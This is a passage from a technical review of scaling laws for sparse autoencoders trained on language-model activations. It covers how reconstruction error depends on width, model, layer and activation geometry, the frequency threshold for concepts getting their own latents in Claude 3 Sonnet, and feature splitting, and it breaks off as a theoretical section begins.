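Matryoshka dictionaries add nested reconstructions to the BatchTopK training objective. BatchTopK already trains only for the full dictionary's error, so this addition can't lower the best achievable error at a given width and k. Matryoshka dictionaries should therefore have the same error as BatchTopK or a higher one. The difference could shrink or grow with width, and none of the studies discussed here fits a width exponent for Matryoshka dictionaries.

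Ghosh and colleagues have already trained suitable BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU reference dictionaries at two widths, with k or the target L0 set to 80 and 160. Measuring the errors of these dictionaries would give a matched slope for each type. Separating that slope from an error floor would require at least a third width, and preferably several more.

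## Differences between subject models and between layers

The fits so far come from a few layers, such as one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one in the middle of Llama-3.1 8B. Anyone planning a dictionary for another model or layer needs to know how well the exponents apply there.

### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with k = 32 on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. Dictionaries for larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same normalized MSE. Their width exponents were also worse, so the extra width needed for a larger model grows as the target error falls.

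The paper plots these results without giving the exponents or the model sizes. Its other fits show the same trend. The width exponent is about 0.26 for GPT-2 small, while the joint law gives 0.16 for GPT-4 at k = 32. At these exponents, halving the removable error would take about 14 times the width for GPT-2 small and 71 times for GPT-4. Size is only one possible reason for the difference, since the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and their dictionaries use activations from different relative depths.

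### Fixed k and models of different dimension

Keeping k at 32 makes the code relatively sparser in a larger model, since 32 is 4.2% of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions but 0.8% of Llama-3.1 8B's 4,096. Because d active latents are enough to reconstruct any d-dimensional activation exactly, the same k brings a small model closer to the point where reconstruction becomes trivial.

Random noise is an extreme case. In d dimensions, the best of n random directions captures about 2 ln n / d of a noise vector's squared length. A code that picks k directions one after another therefore leaves about n^(−2k/d) of the squared length, so the width exponent is 2k/d. Doubling d at the same k halves the exponent, even though the noise is equally unstructured. For k = 32 and d = 768, the estimate is 0.083. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on such noise and measured 0.04, perhaps because an SAE selects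 all its latents in one pass. Real activations have much more structure, but any noise-like part would also become harder to reconstruct as d grows.

Increasing k in proportion to d, instead of keeping it fixed, could change the result considerably, because raising k from 32 to 128 in the GPT-4 law raises the width exponent from 0.16 to 0.22. The comparison within the GPT-4 family covers only k = 32, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference between models would remain if k grew with d.

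Using a fixed k is a fair way to compare how much a reader has to inspect, which is 32 latents whatever the size of the model. It is a less fair test of whether larger models have less sparse structure, because a larger model may have more features active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of about 200 doesn't show whether this is so, since it came from two models of similar dimension.

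Delisle and Tan provide a comparison across model families. They trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models, always with k = 64, a width of 4d and 5 million activations from Wikipedia text. The table shows four of the models:

| Subject model | d | Width | Normalized MSE | Error outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 3,072 | 0.0043 | 0.137 |
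| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 8,192 | 0.0091 | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 9,216 | 0.0440 | 0.198 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 14,336 | 0.0004 | 0.323 |

Qwen has the lowest error by the usual measure and the highest when the direction of its massive activations is excluded. On the second measure, error mostly rises with d, even though the larger models have wider dictionaries. But k is 8.3% of d for GPT-2 small and only 1.8% for Qwen. The Qwen dictionary was also trained on 350 distinct activations per latent, compared with 1,600 for GPT-2 small. Koriagin and colleagues found that about 1,250 were needed in their longest runs on Llama. Both differences raise the larger models' error, so the table doesn't show that their activations are inherently harder to reconstruct.

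### What released suites can show

Several developers have published suites of dictionaries covering every layer of a model. These suites are meant for practical use, and most vary too many things at once to give a scaling law.

One confound is how the activations are prepared. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the dominant direction with the total error in each suite. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. These ratios depend heavily on how the evaluation treats extreme vectors. For a single OpenAI dictionary, the ratio was 10.9 on the original activations and 1.03 on the normalized ones it was trained to reconstruct.

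*Llama Scope* (2024) describes leaving out the activations of the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. This matters because Llama-3.1 8B has most of its massive activations at the first position. Without that position, the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1 8B but is still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Qwen-Scope instead removed activations with extreme lengths, but did not specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried three cutoffs, each removing about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested. This lowered the ratio from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03.

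Width and sparsity are a second confound. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with TopK dictionaries at every layer. Five of the models have dictionaries of only one width, 16 times the activation dimension, so they can't be used to estimate a width exponent. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Their dictionaries have either 32,768 or 131,072 latents, but k also rises from 50 in the narrower dictionaries to 100 in the wider ones.

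According to Gao's GPT-4 formula, changing both width and k in this way would lower the normalized MSE from 0.45 to 0.35, while changing the width alone would lower it only to 0.39. Someone who ignored the change in k would calculate a slope of 0.18 instead of 0.10.

The best type of dictionary may also depend on the subject model. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that, at the same L0, transcoders for Gemma 2 2B increased the model's prediction loss more than SAEs for the MLP outputs did. The paper says transcoders may scale less well to larger models or newer architectures, but it also lists differences in training and errors in its own code or an earlier study's code as possible explanations.

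Gemma Scope is the most useful of these suites for studying scaling because it has at least two widths at every layer and several values of L0 at each width.

### How error changes with depth

Gao and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2 small. In the residual stream, normalized MSE was lowest in the early layers, rose with depth and fell again in the last two. For attention and MLP outputs, it peaked around the sixth of the 12 layers.

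Replacing activations with reconstructions damaged GPT-2's predictions more at each later layer, including the last two, so low reconstruction error in a layer did not mean that the model could predict well from the reconstructions. Latents in early layers were easier to explain with simple token patterns, while those in later layers were better at classification tasks and affected fewer output tokens.

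Dictionaries for early layers also needed noticeably more tokens to converge. If the same is true of other models, a suite of dictionaries all trained on the same number of tokens will be further from convergence at early layers.

Massive activations can also distort a depth profile. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction holds 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. If dictionaries at these layers all captured the dominant direction and reconstructed everything else equally well, the reported error would still be 13 to 15 times higher at the final layer. Gao's profile is less vulnerable to this distortion because the team scaled every activation to length one.

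Layers may also need different numbers of active latents. In the transcoder comparison in *Cross-Layer TopK*, however, letting layers draw on a shared budget of active latents barely lowered the average error compared with giving every layer the same k.

### A width exponent for every layer of Gemma 2

In *The Geometric Wall*, Eslam Zaher and colleagues measured how the benefit of a wider dictionary changes with layer depth. They evaluated 844 residual-stream dictionaries from Gemma Scope, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Every layer of the 2B model has dictionaries with 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and every layer of the 9B model has dictionaries with 16,384 and 131,072. Three layers in each model have dictionaries of up to seven widths.

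For each token, Zaher and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared length of the activation. They then averaged over tokens after discarding the highest and lowest 5% of values, which keeps a few extreme activations from dominating the average. At each layer, they fitted the joint law without its floor. They mostly report the width exponent at k = 50, interpolating between the L0 values of the released dictionaries.

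In both models, the exponent starts high near the input, falls to a low in the middle layers and rises to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. It is low again in the final layers. Extra width therefore helps least in the middle, where researchers often train their dictionaries, and at the end. The exponents measured on two sets of text typically differ by less than 0.005.

The peak Gemma exponent is within about 0.03 of 0.181, the exponent that Gao's law gives for GPT-4 at k = 50 and the same relative depth. Zaher and colleagues call the alignment suggestive, but Gao's exponent describes only the removable error, while the Gemma exponents describe the total error, including any floor. Between 16,384 and 131,072 latents, the total error in Gao's formula falls with a slope of about 0.10, so Gemma's peak is steeper than GPT-4's equivalent slope.

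The difference is larger when the fits include a floor. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B where Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor, the width exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40, about twice GPT-4's. The near match at five-sixths depth is therefore weak evidence that different models have the same profile.

Gemma Scope's uneven token budgets also affect these exponents. Gao's rule that the number of training tokens needed grows as n^0.65 implies about 10 billion tokens for dictionaries with 65,536 latents and about 15 billion for those with 131,072, but Gemma Scope trained both sizes on 8 billion. Undertraining would therefore flatten the exponents for the 9B model more than those for the 2B model.

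The first two layers of Gemma 2 9B may be an extreme example. At k = 50, the wider dictionaries for these layers had higher error than the narrower ones on one of the two sets of text, which is inconsistent with any law of this form if both have converged. Zaher and colleagues had only finished dictionaries, so they could not train these for longer.

### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues attribute the profile to the shape of the activations. If a layer's activations lie close to a surface in activation space, two properties of that surface should affect how well a dictionary can reconstruct the activations.

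The intrinsic dimension of a surface is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on it. The Earth's surface has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space, because latitude and longitude specify any point on it. Gemma 2 activations have 2,304 or 3,584 coordinates, but their estimated intrinsic dimension is only about 15 to 26 at the six layers with extra widths. The estimate comes from comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. These distances tend to be almost equal in a high-dimensional set.

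Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a plane that touches it. To estimate it, Zaher and colleagues fitted one plane to each activation's 30 nearest neighbors and another to its 200 nearest. Both planes fit about equally well if the surface is flat, but if it is curved, a larger share of the variance lies outside the plane fitted to 200 neighbors.

Combinations of the same k latents can only reach points in a flat k-dimensional space. If the activations lie on a curved surface, this space may approximate the surface well near one activation, but the error grows with the square of the distance from that activation. The dictionary therefore needs different groups of latents for different patches of the surface.

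In a rough calculation, halving the patch size cuts the gap to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth, but requires 2^m times as many patches on a surface with m intrinsic dimensions. The error therefore falls approximately as n^(−4/m), where n is the number of patches, which gives an exponent of 0.27 for m = 15 and 0.15 for m = 26. Increasing width reduces the error more slowly when the intrinsic dimension is higher, and higher curvature raises the error at every width. The numbers are only indicative, because the calculation assumes that the patches are equal in size and that the encoder always picks the right latents.

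More active latents can compensate for curvature. Near any point, the surface bends into at most m(m + 1)/2 extra directions, so m + m(m + 1)/2 active latents could cover both the plane and these extra directions. This is 135 latents for m = 15 and 377 for m = 26, far more than the 50 used in the main analysis.

Zaher and colleagues argue that below this number, curvature leaves an error that remains even with infinitely many latents. This can't be right in the limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary has no error even at k = 1, whatever the shape of the surface. In their conclusion, they make the weaker claim that added width reduces this error only slowly over the range anyone can train. The patch calculation supports this weaker claim, so a fitted floor could be the slow part of a curve that never levels off.

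### Predicting the exponent from geometry

Zaher and colleagues tested how well geometric measurements predict a layer's width exponent. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. When they predicted each layer's exponent from a fit to all the other layers, curvature alone gave an R² of 0.87 for the 9B model and 0.98 for the 2B model. Intrinsic dimension alone gave 0.74 and 0.82, respectively. A formula based on curvature and fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92, and one fitted to the 9B model predicted the 2B model's exponents with an R² of 0.97.

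Leaving out one layer at a time is an easy test, because the exponents of neighboring layers are almost the same. A smooth curve drawn through the other layers would also predict the missing one well. Zaher and colleagues therefore divided each model into four blocks of adjacent layers and predicted each block from the rest, omitting the layer on either side of it. For comparison, they made the same predictions using only depth:

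| Predictor | 2B, all layers fitted | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, all layers fitted | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic curve | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, flexible spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The depth curves fitted the known layers well but failed on new blocks, whereas curvature and intrinsic dimension together predicted the new blocks well in both models. Zaher and colleagues also shifted the exponents along the network relative to the geometry, which left both profiles as smooth as before. The exponents matched the geometry better in their true alignment than at any shift.

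This is good evidence that geometry carries information about individual layers, but weaker evidence that it causes the differences in scaling. A depth curve has to extrapolate to a block that was left out of the fit, whereas the geometric predictors use measurements taken inside that block. Other measured properties of a layer would have the same advantage, but the comparison tests geometry only against functions of depth. When fitted to all layers, the flexible spline leaves only about 1% of the variation unexplained, and geometry did not predict that remainder.

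The curvature measure is also closely related to what it predicts. It records how badly a flat approximation fits a neighborhood of activations, and an SAE builds its reconstructions from flat approximations. A strong correlation is therefore less surprising than it would be for an independent property, such as how much a layer contributes to the model's predictions.

Both models are from the Gemma 2 family, so the successful transfer between them may not extend to other families. Koriagin's runs on other layers of Llama-3.1 8B and on three Qwen3 models used a single width, so we cannot compare width exponents across them.

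### Floors at six layers

Zaher and colleagues could fit the full joint law, including a floor, only at the six layers with more than two widths: 5, 12 and 19 in the 2B model and 9, 20 and 31 in the 9B model.

In the 2B model, the removable error had nearly the same exponent at all three layers (0.38 to 0.40). When the fit had no floor, the exponent ranged from 0.23 at the least curved layer to 0.12 at the most curved. This implies that the floor makes up about a third of the error at 16,384 latents in the least curved layer and nearly two thirds in the most curved. Much of the variation in the all-layer profile may therefore come from the floor, and the removable error may fall at a similar rate in many layers. In the 9B model, the removable error fell most slowly at layer 20, which also had the highest intrinsic dimension of the three layers.

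Within each model, layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors. With only three layers per model, this ordering would appear in both models by chance one time in 36.

The fitted floors are uncertain. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues discarded data that no law of this form could produce, such as cases where error rose with width. They kept 193 of 212 combinations of layer, width and k. Most of the discarded ones came from the two largest widths, about 524,000 and 1 million latents, where the dictionaries were furthest from convergence. Less severe undertraining would pass the filter but still make the curve level off early, which raises the fitted floor. All layers had the same token budgets, so this might not change how the layers rank by floor, but it could if some layers need more tokens than others, as they do in GPT-2 small.

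### Synthetic surfaces with known geometry

Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise and fall together across Gemma's layers, so Zaher and colleagues couldn't separate their effects using the released dictionaries. Instead, they generated 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16. Each surface started as a flat sheet. They left 13 flat and bent each of the rest into other directions by adding 256 random cosine waves. The height of the waves controls the curvature, and they chose it independently of the intrinsic dimension.

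They trained TopK dictionaries with k = 32 on every surface, at five widths from 256 to 4,096. They used new points at each training step and applied the same convergence rule at every width. This avoids the uneven token budgets of the Gemma dictionaries.

The analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, because 32 active latents can cover both the plane and the bend at lower dimensions. For these surfaces, the R² values were:

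| Predictor | Rate at which error falls with width | Error at 4,096 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Curvature | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell, and curvature had more influence on how much error remained at the largest width. This agrees with the patch calculation and with the 2B floor fits, in which more curved layers had higher floors but almost the same exponent. It may also explain why curvature was the best single predictor in Gemma, where the fits without a floor mix the two effects. The experiment stopped at 4,096 latents and doesn't show that error would level off in larger dictionaries.

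On the flat surfaces, the dictionaries left less than 0.002% of the squared length unexplained. This was expected, because a flat surface with at most 16 dimensions needs no more than 16 active latents and the dictionaries had 32.

The experiment shows that geometry can change the scaling law when nothing else differs. It is less clear whether this happens in a language model, because the artificial points lie on one smooth surface and contain no sparse features. In a real layer, having more features active on each token could both raise the estimated intrinsic dimension and make reconstruction harder at a fixed k. The Gemma correlations would then look much the same even if curved surfaces contributed little to the error. Testing Zaher's measurements on artificial data with both sparse features and curved surfaces could show how well they distinguish the two explanations.

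## Searches for named concepts and the dictionary size they require

A wider dictionary's lower reconstruction error shows that it captures more of the activations, but not which concepts the extra latents represent. Templeton and colleagues instead started from lists of concepts and checked whether each one had its own latent in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The census of Claude 3 Sonnet

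The search for a single concept has four steps:

1. Give the model a short prompt that ends with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which latents are active on the final token.
2. Take the five latents with the highest activation values.
3. Have Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five responds to.
4. Have a person read the explanations and judge whether any of them specifically names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing about the latent.

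The last step involves some judgment. For example, an explanation that mentions mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, but one that mentions mid-20th century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would barely count.

The team first looked for gaps in what the dictionaries cover. Claude 3 Sonnet, the subject model, can list all the London boroughs when asked, and it can name tens of individual streets in many of them. But even in the largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents, the team found dedicated latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

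They then searched for latents representing chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, to see what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They chose concepts that vary widely in frequency and that a single word expresses with little ambiguity. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in a corpus similar to the dictionaries' training data.

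### An even chance at one over the number of alive latents

Elements that appeared often in the corpus almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a concept became likely to have a latent was similar in all four categories.

Templeton and colleagues located the point at which a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent. In all three dictionaries, this frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

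| Width | Dead | Alive | One over alive latents | Expected mentions in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.7 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.85 |

A concept needs to come up about once per million tokens to have an even chance of being represented in the smallest dictionary, but only once per 12 million tokens in the largest. Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlap, forming an S-shape on a logarithmic frequency scale.

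The rule depends on the number of alive latents, so dead latents reduce what a dictionary can find. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the width grew 32-fold, but the number of alive latents grew only about 11-fold, and the threshold frequency fell by about the same factor. The training recipe can matter as much as the width. Only 7% of the latents in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, so it had more alive latents than Anthropic's dictionary of twice the width. If the rule carries over to GPT-4, their dictionary should contain rarer concepts than Anthropic's.

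For a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, the rule implies a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, 85 times as many as in the largest of the three dictionaries. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in that dictionary, the total width would have to be nearly 3 billion.

The last column of the table shows a problem with measuring the threshold at this scale. A concept at the largest dictionary's threshold would appear less than once, on average, in the 10 million tokens that Anthropic used to identify dead latents, and would have about a 43% chance of not appearing at all. A latent that responded only to the concept's name could easily be counted as dead even though it worked. This happens less often in practice because many latents are also active on text that describes the concept without naming it, as Templeton's team found for countries. But the count of 12 million alive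 latents may still be too low. A sample of 10 million tokens would have only about a 1% chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, so testing the rule at a billion latents would require counting alive latents over billions of tokens.

### Zipf's law and the amount of training data

Templeton and colleagues suggest, as speculation, that the threshold may be connected to Zipf's law. This is the observation that in many collections, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one:

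f(n) = f(1)/n

The millionth most common concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary with N alive latents covers the N most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency of f(1)/N, so the threshold is proportional to 1/N. A mathematical explanation of the power law in width also starts from discovery in order of frequency.

Zipf's law explains why the threshold is proportional to 1/N, but not why it is so close to 1/N. For the law to explain that too, f(1) would have to be close to 1, meaning that the most common concept is present on nearly every token. The threshold also depends on how the researchers count mentions, so its closeness to 1/N could be partly a coincidence.

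The extrapolation to a billion latents is sensitive to the exponent. If frequencies fell as n^(−1.2) instead of n^(−1), the threshold would have fallen by a factor of about 19 instead of 11 from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Those two factors may be hard to tell apart when the curves overlap only approximately. But a concept seen once in a billion tokens would require about 470 million alive latents, less than half as many as under Zipf's law.

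The team also concluded that training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If a dictionary needs m examples of a concept to learn a latent for it, and the rarest concept it should learn has a frequency of 1/N, it needs about mN tokens. This agrees with the roughly 1,250 unique activations per latent that Koriagin and colleagues needed in their longest runs on Llama-3.1 8B. At that ratio, the rarest concept would appear about 1,250 times. Under Gao's rule, the data needed for convergence grows more slowly, as n^0.65, so the loss could stop improving before the rarest latents had enough examples.

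The argument assumes that m is the same for every concept. Nobody has measured m for a language model by training dictionaries of the same width on different amounts of data and repeating the census on each.

### How well the threshold is measured

The frequency estimates are crude. The search looked for a name with a space on either side, so it counted every use of the word "lead" as a mention of the element. Such a search also misses names followed by a comma or a period, and mentions in other languages. If it missed half the mentions of every concept, the true threshold would be twice as high, but the three curves would still overlap after rescaling. The proportionality to 1/N is therefore more certain than the constant.

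The result is also limited to concepts with names. Most things a model represents, such as sarcasm or an error in code, have no single name to search for. Measuring how often they occur requires a way to detect them first, so the census doesn't show whether they follow the same threshold.

The search can also miss latents. It checks only the five most active latents on one token, although up to about 300 may be active there, so a latent for the concept could rank sixth or be active on an earlier token. But because Templeton's search considers five candidates per concept at every width, accidental matches are much less of a concern. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes matching the latents of image-model dictionaries to attributes that people had labeled. Larger dictionaries got inflated scores because having more candidates made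 accidental matches more likely. In the image dictionaries, too, match quality depended on how common the concept was.

It is also unclear whether a concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the text that trained Claude 3 Sonnet, so that the model barely represents it, or because it was rare in the text that trained the dictionary. The two datasets were very similar, and Templeton and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations.

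Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, provide evidence that a dictionary's training data affects which concepts it captures, even when its size is fixed. They fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B separately on general web text and on 13.9 million tokens of web text chosen for its similarity to physics papers. They compared the two resulting dictionaries at an L0 of 100 by checking, for each token in a test set of physics papers, whether any latent had that token among the ten it promotes most strongly. The dictionary fine-tuned on the physics-related text covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms.

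The subject model and the width were the same in both cases, so changing the dictionary's training data was enough to change which rare concepts it covered. Someone interested in a single subject may therefore not need a billion latents, because they can make its concepts more frequent in the training data instead of widening the dictionary. Muhamed and colleagues also report that a training objective that gives more weight to the tokens with the highest loss improved the detection of concepts, so the threshold may depend on the objective as well as the data. The subject model's data still matters, since a dictionary can't find a concept that the model never learned to represent.

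### Later evidence on frequency

No later study appears to have repeated the census on another model, so the threshold still rests on three dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, all trained with the same method. But several studies support the broader claim that dictionaries favor common things. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), for example, reports that the more often a short token sequence occurred, the lower its reconstruction error was and the fewer latents it activated.

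Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest later evidence in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They searched 3.9 million latents in public dictionaries for six models to find those that respond to a single word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 66.5% of these latents stood for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with an expected 26.7%. Rare tokens were underrepresented, as the threshold would suggest, but so were very common ones.

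By a rough calculation, this result is compatible with the threshold. The dictionary has 24,576 latents at each layer, so the even-chance frequency would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this is the frequency of roughly the 2,200th most common token, which is within the overrepresented range. This is a weak test because Cho and colleagues counted latents of a particular kind and did not check whether each token had a latent. A very common word may have several latents for its different uses, none of which would count as a latent for the word alone.

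The constant may not be universal. In their comparison of dictionary collections, the main test found single-word latents to be 46 times as common in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B as in Llama Scope's for Llama-3.1 8B. Some of this gap is an artifact, because the test works poorly on Llama Scope's activation values. A second method, based on decoder directions, found 2,872 such latents in Llama Scope. But the subject model and the training recipe could both affect which concepts get their own latent.

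Near the threshold, chance may also affect whether a dictionary includes a concept. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points, about 35% of latents appeared in only one of them. The census used one dictionary of each width, so a concept missing from that dictionary might have appeared in another run. Searching several dictionaries of the same width could therefore find more concepts than the threshold for any one of them implies.

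### What it means for a concept to have a latent

A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State are together enough to specify New York City. The 40% of London boroughs without latents may likewise be represented by combinations of more general ones. The threshold therefore indicates when a concept becomes easy to find and name, but is little help in determining when information about it first appears in the reconstruction.

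Absorption may also leave a concept only partly covered by its latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives the example of a latent that is active on most tokens starting with the letter S but not on the word "short". A separate latent for "short" is active instead, and its direction also encodes that the word starts with S. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active latent than for two. Testing the general latent on a few typical words would not reveal the exception.

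Templeton's census has the same weakness, since it uses a single prompt per concept. The team checked that the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded strongly to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. But they found it harder to measure how reliably latents in general respond to their concepts, partly because an unbiased sample of text about a concept is difficult to generate.

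### Splitting and new latents

Not all added latents represent new concepts. In the dictionary of 1 million latents, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million dictionary had two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven, each for something more specific. This is called feature splitting. The number of San Francisco latents grew about as fast as the number of alive latents in the whole dictionary, which rose to 2.7 times and then 11 times the original number. If this single example were typical, each subject would keep roughly the same share of the dictionary as it grew.

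Other latents had no counterpart in a smaller dictionary. For example, the two larger dictionaries contained a group of latents about earthquakes near the San Francisco ones, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called stitching to count the two kinds. They trained eight ReLU dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They copied latents from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. The error should fall if a copied latent carries information that the narrower dictionary lacks, and rise if the information is already there, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

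Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so they sorted the latents by similarity. A latent in the wider dictionary counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every direction in the narrower one, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise. An earlier account of the experiments by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives these results for adding latents one at a time from the dictionary of 1,536 to the one of 768:

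| Kind of latent | Number | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 (43%) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 (57%) | 281 | 598 |

One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the narrower dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent was active, the narrower dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher. One would expect this gap if the narrower dictionary had no good way to represent the phrase.

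Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary at once lowered its error by almost 10%. The wider dictionary, with 1,536 latents, had an error 18% lower than the narrow one. However, the stitched dictionary also had more active latents, which tends to lower the error on its own. With its decoder retrained, its L0 was 53, compared with 35 for the narrow dictionary and 40 for the wider one.

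Reconstruction latents mainly improve sparsity. When Leask's team swapped them in for the similar latents in the narrower dictionary, almost all swaps lowered the number of active latents, but most raised the error. A dictionary with a fixed k can use the freed latents to represent something else, so splitting could indirectly contribute to the fall in error as width grows. The scaling laws can't show how much of that fall comes from splitting and how much from newly found concepts.

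The share of novel latents depends on how novelty is defined. If every latent that lowered the error counted as novel, the share would be 59% instead of 43%. Bussmann and Leask call the 0.7 threshold somewhat arbitrary, and they give a share of about 35% for larger dictionaries in general. The method also worked on two Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, but there, adding latents changed from lowering the error to raising it at a similarity of about 0.4. Using one threshold for every model would therefore give misleading shares.

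Most of the novelty does seem to come from width. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7, so only 6% would count as novel. Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement between TopK dictionaries, but they used a stricter test that matched latents one-to-one, while Leask and colleagues let several latents share a counterpart.

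Bussmann and Leask also combined the novel latents from dictionaries of several widths and retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens. The resulting dictionary had about 40,000 latents and a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. As with the smaller stitched dictionary, part of the improvement came from extra active latents. A version with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

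### Latents that combine several concepts

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary, which suggests that they combine concepts rather than split one. For example, using a single latent for "blue square" is sparser than using one for the color and another for the shape, but it adds no concept that the narrower dictionary lacks.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second, much smaller dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to approximate each direction. For example, the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and, less obviously, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these decompositions, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a latent's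 parts and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The small dictionary's latents were similar to those of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A narrow dictionary can therefore represent part of what a wide one has dedicated latents for, much as in the New York example. However, the small dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance could be information specific to Einstein and other individual concepts, or noise in the directions that the wider dictionary learned.

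## Mathematical models of why the laws take this form

A wider dictionary captures new features, but it also splits features that a narrower one already captures. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath worked out how a dictionary should allocate a limited number of latents among the subject model's features. Their solution gives a power law for the loss and shows how a few common features could take up most of a very wide dictionary.

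### Dividing latents among features

In the model, an activation is a sum of features, each in its own subspace. Feature i is present on a small share p_i of tokens. If the dictionary gives it n_i latents, the average loss on those tokens is L_i(n_i), which combines the squared error and the sparsity penalty. The best dictionary minimizes

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), subject to Σ n_i = N

where N is the width, written as n in earlier sections. The loss splits into separate terms like this only under three assumptions:

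- each latent is active only when one particular feature is present;
- the latent's direction lies within that feature's subspace;
- the subspaces of different features are at right angles.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate these assumptions. Absorption violates the assumption that each latent represents one feature, and superposition means that feature directions can't all be exactly orthogonal. Better training wouldn't necessarily remove these problems. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse reconstruction can favor splitting, absorption and merging even when researchers know the true features.

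### When every feature needs one latent

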